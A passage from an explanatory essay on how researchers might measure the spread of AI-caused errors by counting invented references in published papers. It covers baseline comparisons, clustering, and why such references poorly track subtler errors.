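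If errors began to last longer mainly in subjects where people had switched to AI, that would be better evidence of damage than a fall in traffic. Researchers would still have to rule out other reasons editors had left those subjects.

### Invented references as a marker

Invented references are one kind of AI error that is unusually easy to trace in scientific papers. A language model may cite a paper that doesn't exist, with plausible authors, a title and a journal. If the reference appears in a published article, the authors, reviewers and editors probably never looked it up. Researchers can search databases for every reference in thousands of articles and check by hand those they can't find, without needing to understand the science.

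A reference can be untraceable even if AI wasn't involved, because people garble titles and copy each other's mistakes, and databases omit some books, reports and papers in languages other than English. Researchers therefore need the same count for articles published before ChatGPT. If 0.3% of references were untraceable in 2021 and 0.8% are today, the increase of 0.5 percentage points is a rough estimate of AI's contribution. This assumes that the databases cover today's references as well as they covered the older ones, but they may not yet include very recent papers.

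Invented references, like wrong claims in chatbot answers, may cluster, so researchers should report both the share of references that are invented and the share of articles that contain at least one.

An invented reference in an article shows that peer review missed an error, but not that the article's conclusions are wrong or that any reader formed a false belief. The sentence that cites it may be true, just as an ungrounded answer from a search engine may be.

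Subtler errors are harder to trace than invented references. If an author uses AI to summarise a real paper and the summary presents a correlation as a cause, the reference will still match a database entry, so someone would have to read both papers to notice the error. Even then, they couldn't tell from the error whether AI was responsible, because a hurried human might make the same mistake.

The number of invented references is therefore a poor guide to the number of subtle errors, especially over time. Suppose a journal's articles contain 10 invented references and 50 real ones that don't support the claims attached to them. The journal starts checking automatically that every reference exists, which leaves 1 invented reference and the same 50 unsupported claims. The number of invented references falls by 90%, but the total number of errors falls by only 15%.

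Invented references may be more useful for studying what happens to an error after publication. Researchers can count how many later articles copy each one and measure how long a journal takes to correct it. These figures would give rough estimates of two inputs to the encyclopedia model, how fast errors spread and how often people correct them. Subtle errors would probably last longer than invented references, because finding one takes a careful reading instead of a quick search.
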